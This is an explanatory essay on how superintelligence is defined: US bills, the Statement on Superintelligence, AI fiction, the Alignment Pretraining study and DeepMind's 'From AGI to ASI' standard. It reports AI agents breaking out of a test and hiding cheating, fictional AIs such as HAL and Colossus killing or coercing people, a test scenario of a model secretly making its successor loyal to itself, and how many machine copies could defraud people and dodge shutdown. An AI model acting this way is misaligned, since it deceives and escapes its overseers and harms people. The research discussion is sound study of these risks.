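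Under the Sanders-Casar definitions, the model would be a superintelligence if it matched ordinary adults across a broad range of tasks, regardless of its autonomy or the risks it posed. The two bills would differ most clearly on a model with wide abilities that could not escape control even after easy modifications. They would also differ on a narrow system that could bring down governments through hacking and deception but was useless at nearly everything else. Sanders and Casar's second alternative would include that system, but Hawley and Blumenthal's definition would not.

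That second alternative is the only one of these definitions that requires the machine to prevail against opponents, which also makes it the hardest to apply. An examiner can give a model a thousand tax forms but cannot let it try to disempower humanity. The examiner would have to test smaller abilities, such as breaking into a computer or persuading a stranger, and then judge whether together they were enough to disempower humanity.

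### Does the ban also cover human-level AI?

The word "match" is the main difficulty with the Sanders-Casar bill's first alternative. People in the field usually call a machine that equals humans across most kinds of thinking "artificial general intelligence" and reserve "superintelligence" for something beyond it. Bostrom's definition, for instance, requires a large lead over humans in virtually all domains, whereas the Sanders-Casar summary requires only equality, and only in a broad range of domains.

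Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the sponsors' announcement referred to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and tried to hide their cheating. That gives the objection some support, since it sounds like the ability to deceive humans. Sanders and Casar might answer that this is the reason for the bill. But Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. If "human" means an ordinary adult, the first alternative would probably ban the models medical researchers would most want to use.

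A law could reasonably set its threshold at machines that equal humans. A company that has one machine as capable as a competent engineer can run thousands of copies, each working day and night at a speed no person can match. Bostrom would call a sufficiently large and effective group of these copies a collective superintelligence. A law that applied only once a single copy greatly exceeded every human might take effect too late.

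That argument would be stronger if the bill concerned only testing or licensing. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill could work with a vague definition of superintelligence because its penalties depend on a count of operations. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, whether someone goes to prison could depend on the definition, and a developer would need to know in advance whether a new model was legal. The simplest fix would be to specify which humans the machine must match, at what kinds of work, and whether the comparison is with one copy or all the copies the developer can run. The first alternative in the definition doesn't have to cover a machine that is dangerous without being better than experts, because the second already does.

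Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for something "more measured". Congress has passed neither bill. The idea of a ban has also spread to the UK, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on a bill there.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and the companies

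An earlier draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes a demand from a petition with a much higher bar, the Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the statement in October 2025. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. They call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in".

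The Statement describes superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No current model comes close, since a model would normally fail to qualify if some people were still better at even one kind of thinking. Someone could therefore consistently sign the Statement and oppose the Sanders-Casar definition. The Statement also allows for its proposed ban to be lifted, while Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban.

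The Statement says that many of the leading AI companies aim to build such a system, and some of them have put the word "superintelligence" in their names. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. These names describe what the companies hope to build, and Safe Superintelligence did not have a superintelligence when it opened.

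Companies have also stretched the word to suit their products. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promises a "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own goals, and Microsoft wants a "humanist" one that would stay under human control. Neither adjective specifies how much better than people the system would be. The order does not bind private companies, but Meta and Elon Musk have begun using Trump's term since it was issued, according to The Korea Times. A company that adopts the term can end up using the same word for the product it sells today and the machine it hopes to build.

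### Vallor's objection to "superhuman"

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks this way of talking does harm even when the definitions are clear. In *The Danger of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), an essay in the magazine *Noema*, she argues that it belittles human beings. AI companies tend to measure intelligence by performance at tasks, especially tasks that people will pay for. OpenAI, for instance, defines artificial general intelligence by whether a system outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". A machine can score higher than humans by such a measure without feeling or wanting anything, or understanding why the work matters.

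Vallor objects to the step from there to "superhuman". Calling the machine *more* than human implies that the scale measured what it is to be human, and that care, imagination and moral judgement were extras. She worries that people who accept this will come to see themselves as slow, unreliable machines, and will be more willing to hand over decisions they ought to make themselves.

She is right that using "superhuman" without qualification invites this. A hospital manager who hears that a system is "superhuman" at medicine may assume that it can replace a nurse, when the evidence is only that it reads scans more accurately. A nurse also notices when a patient is frightened and decides what to do about it.

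But the word does no such harm when it comes with a task. A crane is superhuman at lifting, and nobody thinks less of weightlifters because of it. If a program plays chess better than any human, it doesn't follow that chess matters or that the program is better at friendship. Always saying what the machine is better at may solve Vallor's problem without giving up the word.

Her argument also has less force against the bills than against the order. Sanders and Casar's second alternative concerns what a machine could do to people, and a machine that could disempower humanity would be just as dangerous without feelings. The order is much closer to what she objects to, because it attaches "super" to the whole technology and requires no evidence that any of it is better than a person at anything.

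## Intelligent machines in fiction: HAL 9000, Colossus, Holly and Golem XIV

Novelists and film-makers were describing superhuman machines decades before governments and companies began using the word "superhuman". These fictional machines often get their way against people, but much of their power comes from what they control rather than how well they think. Colossus, HAL 9000, Holly and Golem XIV are four well-known examples, and Holly, the least impressive of them, is the best at outwitting others.

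### Where the four machines get their power

In a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones and the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the United States builds a computer called Colossus to run its nuclear weapons. Its designers seal it inside a mountain so that nobody can interfere with it. Colossus soon discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile, and the governments give in, more because they are threatened than because they are outwitted.

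The film does include a contest of wits. Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, pretends that a colleague is his lover, and the computer lets them meet in private, where they plot against it. Technicians also begin secretly disabling the missiles during routine maintenance, but Colossus notices, lets them carry on, and then sets off two warheads in their silos. It outwits the technicians, but without warheads it could have done little with what it knew about the sabotage.

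HAL 9000 runs the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It knows the real purpose of the mission, which the two astronauts who are awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, do not. When they shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, it reads their lips through the window. HAL now knows more than they do, but its attacks rely on the equipment it controls. It uses a pod to kill Poole outside the ship, turns off the life support of three sleeping crew members, and refuses to open the doors for Bowman. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock without a helmet, which HAL had dismissed as too difficult. HAL has no plan for stopping him once he is inside, and he disconnects it by hand.

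Holly, the ship's computer in the BBC comedy *Red Dwarf*, boasts of an IQ of 6,000, "the same IQ as 6,000 PE teachers", but mostly runs the ship badly. In the 1988 episode "Queeg", a strict backup computer called Queeg takes over, makes the crew work for their food, and beats Holly at chess in a match for control of the ship. After the crew say a sad goodbye, Holly reappears and reveals that Queeg never existed and that Holly played both parts as a practical joke. Holly got the crew to do work they would have refused if they had known the truth, without threatening anyone with missiles as Colossus does. The joke worked because Holly knew how the crew would react and was their only source of information about the ship's computers.

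Golem XIV, in the Polish writer Stanisław Lem's book of the same name, is a supercomputer that the American military builds for strategic planning. According to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, it stops helping people win wars because it considers war illogical. Instead it lectures scientists about human evolution and its own mind. In one lecture it argues that living bodies are only a means of passing on the genetic code, and that evolution's later products are worse designs than its early ones. An alga, for instance, lives directly on sunlight, while an eagle has to hunt. The lectures are meant to show Golem's superiority through the quality of its thinking rather than by outwitting anyone. This is hard for an author to do, since Lem had to think of every argument himself.

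### Writing a character cleverer than the author

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, met the difficulty of writing about superhuman intelligence early in his career. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee with human-level intelligence and a radio link to a government database. He never wrote the "important" sequel, about the first human to have his intelligence amplified. By his own account, which *Vinge's Law* reproduces, he once tried something similar, but the editor John W. Campbell rejected it, telling him, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that authors should keep superhumanly intelligent characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He later thought of making the superman senile as another option.

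Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, turned Campbell's objection into the rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. An author cannot know exactly what a cleverer person would think of without being able to think of it too. Similarly, anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's chess moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. It is much easier to predict that Deep Blue will win. An author can likewise write that a machine defeated humanity, but a plot usually has to show some of how the machine did it.

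James Wallace Harris calls Campbell's view "silly" in *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (Classics of Science Fiction, 2025). Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed, and had already published *Slan*, a novel about superhumans. Harris's best example is *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation turns a man with a learning disability into a genius. Readers have no trouble believing that he learns new languages and succeeds academically.

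Harris is right about achievements. An author can write that a character cured cancer, or that a ship reached Mars, without knowing how to do either. It is harder to write a story that depends on how the character thought of something. Stories about outwitting usually do, because readers want to see the trick.

Authors can still cheat a little, as Yudkowsky points out, by planting what the character will need in earlier chapters, choosing only puzzles the character can solve, and declaring that an idea that sounds good also works. A real plan might fail for many mundane reasons, such as a guard being off sick. The author also decides what the opponents do, so no plan in a novel is tested against an opponent who acts independently.

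More often, authors substitute something easier to write. The obvious choice is control of machinery, as with HAL and Colossus. Another is speed. The novelist Larry Niven has observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. In *Technological Singularity*, first presented in 1993, Vinge (2013) calls a sped-up human mind only "weakly superhuman" and asks whether a very fast dog would reach any human insight in a thousand years of thinking. Authors can also give a character perfect recall, since they can look up whatever the character needs to remember. Vinge's chimpanzee, for example, identifies Soviet spies by combining facts from the database.

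The easiest substitute for showing superhuman intelligence is to make the machine sound certain. HAL speaks calmly and says that no computer of its type has ever made a mistake. It then reports a fault in an antenna unit that turns out to be working perfectly.

Vinge concluded from the rejected story that if writers cannot portray minds greater than their own, nobody can foresee what will happen once such minds exist. He called that point the Singularity. In the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*, he explains that Mark Twain, if brought forward to the 21st century, would understand the period within a day or two, but nobody could ever explain it to a goldfish. For some of his novels, he invented a galaxy with regions where superhuman intelligence is physically impossible, so that he could set stories there.

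But a forecaster needs less detail than a novelist. A person can decide whether to bet against Deep Blue without knowing what moves it will make, and can foresee that control of missiles may be hard to take back from a computer. Vinge's argument works best against detailed predictions like those in stories.

### What AI stories are about

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge surveyed 300 fiction and non-fiction works about AI for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They found four hopes, each with a parallel fear, and argued that control separates each hope from its fear. For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal summarised each hope and fear in one sentence and surveyed 1,078 people online, weighting the sample to represent the British public. They asked respondents who had heard of AI whether they had come across these ideas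 in the media or in conversation.

| Hope | Had heard it | Parallel fear | Had heard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI medicine lets us live forever | 19% | Inhumanity: we become more machine than human | 13% |
| Ease: computers do more of our daily tasks | 53% | Obsolescence: machines replace the need for humans | 55% |
| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | Alienation: we prefer AI to other people | 20% |
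| Dominance: AI provides smarter weapons | 30% | Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 44% |

In *Colossus*, a government builds the ultimate weapon to gain dominance, and the weapon soon takes over. The generals in Lem's *Golem XIV* also hope for dominance, but their machine gives lectures instead.

In the survey, 30% thought an uprising was likely and 16% thought it unlikely. But the wording mentioned only computers becoming "more powerful than us", which could happen through force or because people had come to depend on them. None of the eight categories is specifically about machines outwitting people, so the figures do not measure how many Britons expected that.

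The survey results also don't show that films caused the fear. A quarter of the 622 people who described AI in their own words mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned any fiction. Six of those named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.*, and two named *The Terminator*. People can pick up an idea from a film without mentioning it, and Cave and colleagues considered the number too small to support a conclusion.

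### Yudkowsky's case against fictional evidence

Yudkowsky found that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he argues that such stories are a bad starting point for thinking about AI, even for people who know the stories are invented.

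Fiction writers choose events because they are entertaining. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that no one makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such an extinction may be much more probable than human heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch.

A story also has to be specific. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20%, and a mysterious black disc with 45%. An author has to choose one, and each such choice makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a story contains ten independent details, each with an even chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is one in 1,024.

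Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. As an illustration, he treats the future in *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, as a 100-bit proposition, or one possibility among 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>). Narrowing these to four would take 98 bits of evidence, and choosing among the four would take only two more. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will put us in capsules has skipped the first 98 bits. Most of the effort in forecasting goes into deciding which possibilities deserve attention.

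Yudkowsky also thinks that people mix up films with memories of real events. People who cite *The Terminator* treat it as a historical precedent, even though they do not believe it happened. Yudkowsky once made the same mistake. Someone had cited a rather weak character in a Vinge novel as evidence that linking brains to computers would not increase intelligence much. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character's medical history.

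The argument applies equally to reassuring stories. In *2001*, the astronaut who disconnects HAL gets back into the ship through an airlock that Kubrick chose to put there, so the film is not evidence that people could always unplug a dangerous computer.

### Stories as thought experiments

The usual defence is that stories test ideas rather than predict events. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues that fiction lets the public reason about frightening scenarios. People can then dismiss unfounded fears, while fears that at first seemed too far-fetched to consider fairly may gain credibility.

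In *Colossus*, the designers make the computer impossible to interfere with so that no enemy can disable it, which means that they cannot disable it either. That conclusion follows from the set-up, so a reader can check the reasoning even though the story is invented. The film is not evidence of how likely a real defence computer would be to try to rule the world, because the scriptwriters decided that this one would.

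A story is therefore useful when its lesson holds outside the plot. Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with this, and he and Nate Soares later used an invented AI in their book to illustrate how a superintelligence might win. The risk is that readers will also remember the parts that hold only within the plot. Asimov's laws of robotics are an example. Many of his plots depend on the laws going wrong, and Dihal calls the laws a storytelling device in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, yet a US Navy report referred to them.

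### Did science fiction revive the idea of superintelligence?

Wilks complains instead that science fiction helped motivate the revival of the idea of superintelligence in Bostrom's 2014 book. He thinks HAL influenced Bostrom's main scenario, in which a single machine with a fixed final goal cooperates until it is strong enough to strike. HAL was also a single machine, good at everything, with a goal its passengers did not know about.

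The resemblance is real, but the dates make it weak evidence. Wilks traces the idea to Good's 1965 paper and to a 1951 broadcast by the mathematician Alan Turing, who worried that a thinking machine might think better than we do. Turing mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments, 17 years before Bowman did it on screen. Good later advised Kubrick on *2001*, so some of the influence ran from science to fiction.

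Vinge supports Wilks's view better than HAL does. He came to the idea of the Singularity partly through failing to write a story. His essay, which quotes Good at length, then brought the idea to people who worked on technology. The novelist Ted Chiang, in an essay excerpted by (Roughly) Daily, says the Singularity has since become a trope in the technology industry as well as in fiction. So science fiction probably helped to spread the idea.

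An idea inspired by fiction can still be right. Robert Goddard became interested in spaceflight after reading H. G. Wells's novel about a Martian invasion, and he went on to build the first liquid-fuelled rocket. Wilks has stronger objections to Bostrom, such as asking why a superintelligence would keep its goals fixed, and these don't depend on whether films influenced Bostrom.

### AI stories as training data

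Stories about AI may affect how AI behaves. A language model learns by predicting text, much of it from the internet, which contains a lot of writing about machines that lie and seize power. A model asked to act as an AI assistant might therefore imitate those machines. Researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment". A misaligned model acts in ways that its developer did not intend and would not approve of.

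Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a small language model with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI from that text, along with fictional villains such as HAL. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% more, made up of AI-written documents in which AIs faced difficult choices and behaved badly for one version and well for the other. These documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots.

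The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The extra documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios, which were based on articles and similar sources. The documents did not cover the other 1,503, which were based on textbooks, so the researchers could test whether any effect spread to new situations. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

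| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Documents about bad AI had a small effect, and only on the scenarios they resembled. Choosing at random would give 50%, so both the 45% and the 51% are close to chance. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, because of the cost, and a second run might have differed by a few points. The documents about good AI had a much larger effect, which spread to the textbook scenarios.

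Removing AI discussion also helped, which suggests that ordinary web text makes models somewhat worse. But the filter took out technical writing and news as well as stories, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from fiction.

Commercial models go through further training that teaches them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After a version of this training, and when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about good AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about bad AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm persisted.

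All these models were far less capable than today's frontier models, and they only had to pick between two written answers. A model that picks the answer in which it deceives its developers shows a preference, but the test doesn't require it to deceive anyone.

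## Google DeepMind's 2026 yardstick for superintelligence

In June 2026, researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind published a standard for superintelligence that is far stricter than the ones in Congress. Their paper, *From AGI to ASI*, compares superintelligence with groups of human experts and bases that comparison on a mathematical definition of intelligence that covers every task a computer could simulate.

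### Ten years' work by tens of thousands of experts

To count as an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a machine would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem. It would also have to finish sooner, perhaps in a tenth of the time, and be similarly superior in virtually every area of human activity. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does not qualify because it does only one thing. A machine that only matched human experts at everything would not qualify either.

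The machine would have about one year to do better than tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. Over that decade, 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 person-years, equal to 5,000 careers of 40 years each, and 90,000 experts would put in 900,000 person-years.

Person-years measure effort, and some problems cannot be solved better by adding more effort. Twenty thousand people taking turns at a game of chess cannot play better than one grandmaster. The DeepMind researchers therefore credit the experts with the best result the group could achieve, whether it comes from one member or from a team of the ideal size. In a chess match, the group could let its best player decide every move.

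The experts may use only the technology, textbooks and education of 2010. People become more capable as their tools improve, so without a fixed date the standard would keep rising. The experts could even spend nine years building a superintelligence and the tenth asking it for the answer, and then no machine could ever count as better than people. The DeepMind researchers judge that ten years would be too short to do this from a 2010 starting point, and the world's AI researchers had not done it by 2020.

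The fixed date keeps the standard stable but makes it less informative about a real contest between a machine and people. People trying to stop a machine today would have today's technology, including other AI systems. A machine might find security flaws faster than any number of experts from 2010 and still lose to a modern security team.

Nobody could run this comparison, because each task would need thousands of experts, a decade, and some way of making them forget everything they had learned since 2010. *From AGI to ASI* concedes that the test is completely impractical, so it uses a theoretical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, to explain what more and less intelligence mean.

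### The Legg-Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also worked on the DeepMind report, proposed the score in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Here, an agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, including a person at a keyboard. An environment is everything the agent interacts with, including whatever decides its rewards.

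In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and a player guesses how many will land heads. A player who guesses correctly keeps both coins. With fair coins the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

The score adds up an agent's results over all environments:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*)

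Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. For example, a very short program can print a trillion zeros, but a long record of coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight in the sum.

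Suppose there were only three tasks, with descriptions of one, two and three bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that scores 0 on the first two tasks and a perfect 1 on the third gets 0.125. A generalist that scores 0.6 on every task gets 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.525, more than four times as much.

The weights must be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also fits all four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth, which would be a wrong answer on an IQ test.

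*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The principle seems safer for number puzzles, whose setters like simple rules, than for the tasks that matter to people, which need not have short descriptions. The weighting also favours simple environments very heavily. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have descriptions longer than 100 bits (about enough to store a dozen letters), yet those with descriptions of 100 bits or fewer almost completely determine the score.

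### AIXI, the highest scorer

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as possibly the one it is in, and assigns higher probabilities to the simpler ones. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted what it saw and lowers the probability of the others. It then calculates the expected reward from every course of action and takes the first step of the best one. It explores whenever the information is likely to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring, so it needs no separate instruction to be curious.

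AIXI does at least as well on average as any other agent, but it can still do badly in a particular environment. *Universal Intelligence* describes a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or No?" The player gets the note only by answering yes. By the 13th note, any sensible player will be saying yes every time, but the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

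No computer can run AIXI. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, a computer would have to know which shorter programs eventually finish and which run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but the straightforward ones need enormous increases for modest gains. The score is incomputable for the same reason, but a tester can estimate it by measuring how well an agent does in randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness developed a prototype test based on the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

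### The score depends on the description language

A program that takes ten bits in one programming language may take fifty in another, so the weights depend on the choice of language. The effect can be large, since adding even 20 bits to a description divides its weight by about a million. Mathematicians often still treat it as minor, because the lengths in two languages never differ by more than the fixed length of a program that translates between them.

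The three-task example shows how changing the language can reverse a ranking. In the second row of this table, which uses a different language, the third task has the shortest description.

| Language | Weight of task 1 | Weight of task 2 | Weight of task 3 | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.125 | 0.525 |
| Alternative | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.4125 |

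Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect of the choice of language can be as large as anyone likes. They design an environment that never rewards an agent whose first action is the same as AIXI's, and gives any other agent full reward forever. They then choose a language that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. In that language, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. They also proved that every computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum in some language.

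Leike and Hutter call these languages unnatural. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple languages would barely change the scores of highly intelligent machines. They may be right, but there is no agreed way to tell a natural language from an unnatural one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument that no weighting of tasks is neutral therefore applies to the Legg-Hutter score too.

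A machine that was better at everything would escape the problem, as would a decathlete who won all ten events. But Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can be better than its rivals in all computable environments, because for any agent, some environment rewards it and punishes its rival. A machine can therefore be better at everything only within a limited set of tasks, such as the ones people care about.

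*From AGI to ASI* places intelligence on a continuum rather than relying on exact scores. AIXI is at the far end, and superintelligence lies somewhere between AIXI and a typical human. This is a reasonable rough picture, but it cannot be used to rank two closely matched machines with different strengths.

### Six advantages of digital minds

*From AGI to ASI* lists six ways a machine, unlike a brain, can improve with more computing power. It can take in and give out information faster, think faster, hold more in memory, move from one computer to another, make exact copies of itself, and share what it has learned directly with other machines. How much these abilities would help against people depends on the contest, but they would certainly help a machine that tried to defraud accountants by telephone.

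Copying would probably help the most. A human swindler who succeeds with one accountant in 200 needs weeks to call a thousand of them, and by then some will have warned the others. A thousand copies of a machine could make all the calls in the same 15 minutes. If the copies also shared what they learned, they could all stop using an excuse within seconds of it failing on one call.

Fast thinking would let the machine consider thousands of possible replies in the pause between two sentences. An accountant could remove much of this advantage by taking the weekend to think before answering. Fast input and output would matter more in an attack on a computer network than in a conversation, because a person can only listen at the usual speed. With a large memory, the machine could recall every supplier the firm had ever named in public, but not a password that nobody had written down.

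Moving between computers could help the machine after someone discovered the fraud, though it would not make the machine more convincing. Switching off one computer does not stop a program that is also running on another. But today's frontier models need a lot of specialised hardware, which limits where they could run.

Some of these advantages would also help the people the system was trying to outwit. Identical copies have the same weaknesses, so a question that exposes one is likely to expose them all. Whoever controls the computer can also make a copy and put it through the same situation a thousand times to see how it behaves, which investigators can't do with a human swindler.

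*From AGI to ASI* also cites a possible disadvantage of faster communication, suggested by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. People take in and give out information so slowly that they have to build detailed mental models of the world and of one another to communicate. A machine with much faster connections might never need such models and so might not develop them, in which case it would lack something it needs to outwit people. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems some of this understanding, but the DeepMind researchers are unsure whether it gives them enough.

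Many fast copies of an expert-level machine could also meet DeepMind's standard, even if no single copy were cleverer than an expert. Twenty thousand copies, each running at ten times human speed, would do 200,000 person-years of work in one year, combining what Bostrom calls speed and collective superintelligence. The DeepMind researchers estimate that each year hardware improves 1.5-fold, investment grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Multiplied together, these come to 11.25, which the researchers round down to ten. At that rate, a company able to run 20 copies today could run 20,000 in three years.

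Twenty thousand copies of a model may not work as well as the same number of human experts. A human research field benefits from people who trained differently and disagree with one another, and the DeepMind researchers consider it an open question whether near-identical models can benefit in the same way.

### What no intelligence could do

However intelligent a machine is, it has to obey the laws of physics. Light travels only about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so distant parts of a large computer cannot exchange information instantly. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, and a given space can hold only so much information. *From AGI to ASI* lists these limits along with several others. They offer people little protection, because both brains and present-day computers are very far from reaching them.

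The fixed pace of experiments is a more practical constraint. A machine can simulate a physical process instead of waiting for it, but only as well as it understands the process. If a problem requires doctors to follow patients for five years, no machine can solve it in one year, so DeepMind's standard has to make an exception for such problems or no machine will ever meet it.

Some problems would take too much computation to solve exactly. To play provably perfect chess, a machine would have to search through more possible games than any computer could ever examine, but a program can beat every human without playing perfectly. The DeepMind researchers point out that good approximations often make this kind of limit irrelevant in practice, and that finding an approximation may be the only way to learn how good one can be. There is also no program that can determine, for every program, whether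 it will ever finish. People cannot do that either, so this limit gives them no advantage over machines.

Some supposed limits on computation are only conjectures. One of these, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, concerns puzzles where the task is to set each of *n* variables to true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions, with at most three variables in each. It states that the time needed to solve the hardest such puzzles grows exponentially with *n*. In October 2026 two AI-generated papers proved it false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes the shock among computer scientists and explains how an older, weaker hypothesis could take its place.

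The disproof only concerns what happens as *n* grows without limit, so it did not make ordinary puzzles easy. The new methods may be slower than the old ones at every size anyone could use. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that one family of these methods offers no gain on general puzzles with fewer than about 2<sup>6000</sup> variables. That is far more variables than the observable universe has atoms, so nobody could write such a puzzle down.

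In a contest, a machine's ignorance may limit it more than any of these things. It can only reason from what it has observed, and no measurement is perfectly precise. In a chaotic system, small errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors double every day, a forecast remains useful for

*t* = log<sub>2</sub>(*E* / *e*) days

where *e* is the error at the start and *E* is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds log<sub>2</sub>(1,000), or about ten days. Another thousandfold improvement adds ten more. A more intelligent forecaster might build a better model of the system, but could not recover details that nobody had measured.

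A plan that depends on human behaviour can go wrong in a similar way, although human behaviour does not follow such a neat rule. An accountant might refuse to make a payment because a colleague walked past and asked about it. A machine that can watch what happens and adjust does not need to predict that refusal weeks ahead, just as a driver does not need to predict every bend in the road. Unpredictability is a bigger problem for a plan that has to work the first time, because a single surprise could expose the plan.

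### Measuring speed of adaptation instead

Yann LeCun, one of the scientists behind modern AI, and three colleagues reject both general intelligence and the Legg-Hutter score as goals. Their paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, proposes measuring speed of adaptation instead. They argue that a machine with finite energy cannot be good at infinitely many things, because each would receive almost none of it. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method is best for every problem.

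These arguments are weaker against the Legg-Hutter score than they seem. The theorem treats all problems as equally important, but the score gives most of its weight to simple ones. Leike and Hutter also proved that, in a version of the score where later rewards count for less, a computable agent can get arbitrarily close to the maximum. It would only have to follow a long enough stored list of the actions AIXI would take. But nobody could produce such a list, so LeCun and his colleagues are right that the score is not a practical target.

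LeCun and his colleagues also deny that human intelligence is general. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good only by comparison with other people, since an ordinary computer can beat him. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected to this view in December 2025, and Elon Musk had agreed with him. Hassabis holds that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his colleagues reply that real people never have enough and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims may be true, because only Hassabis assumes unlimited resources.

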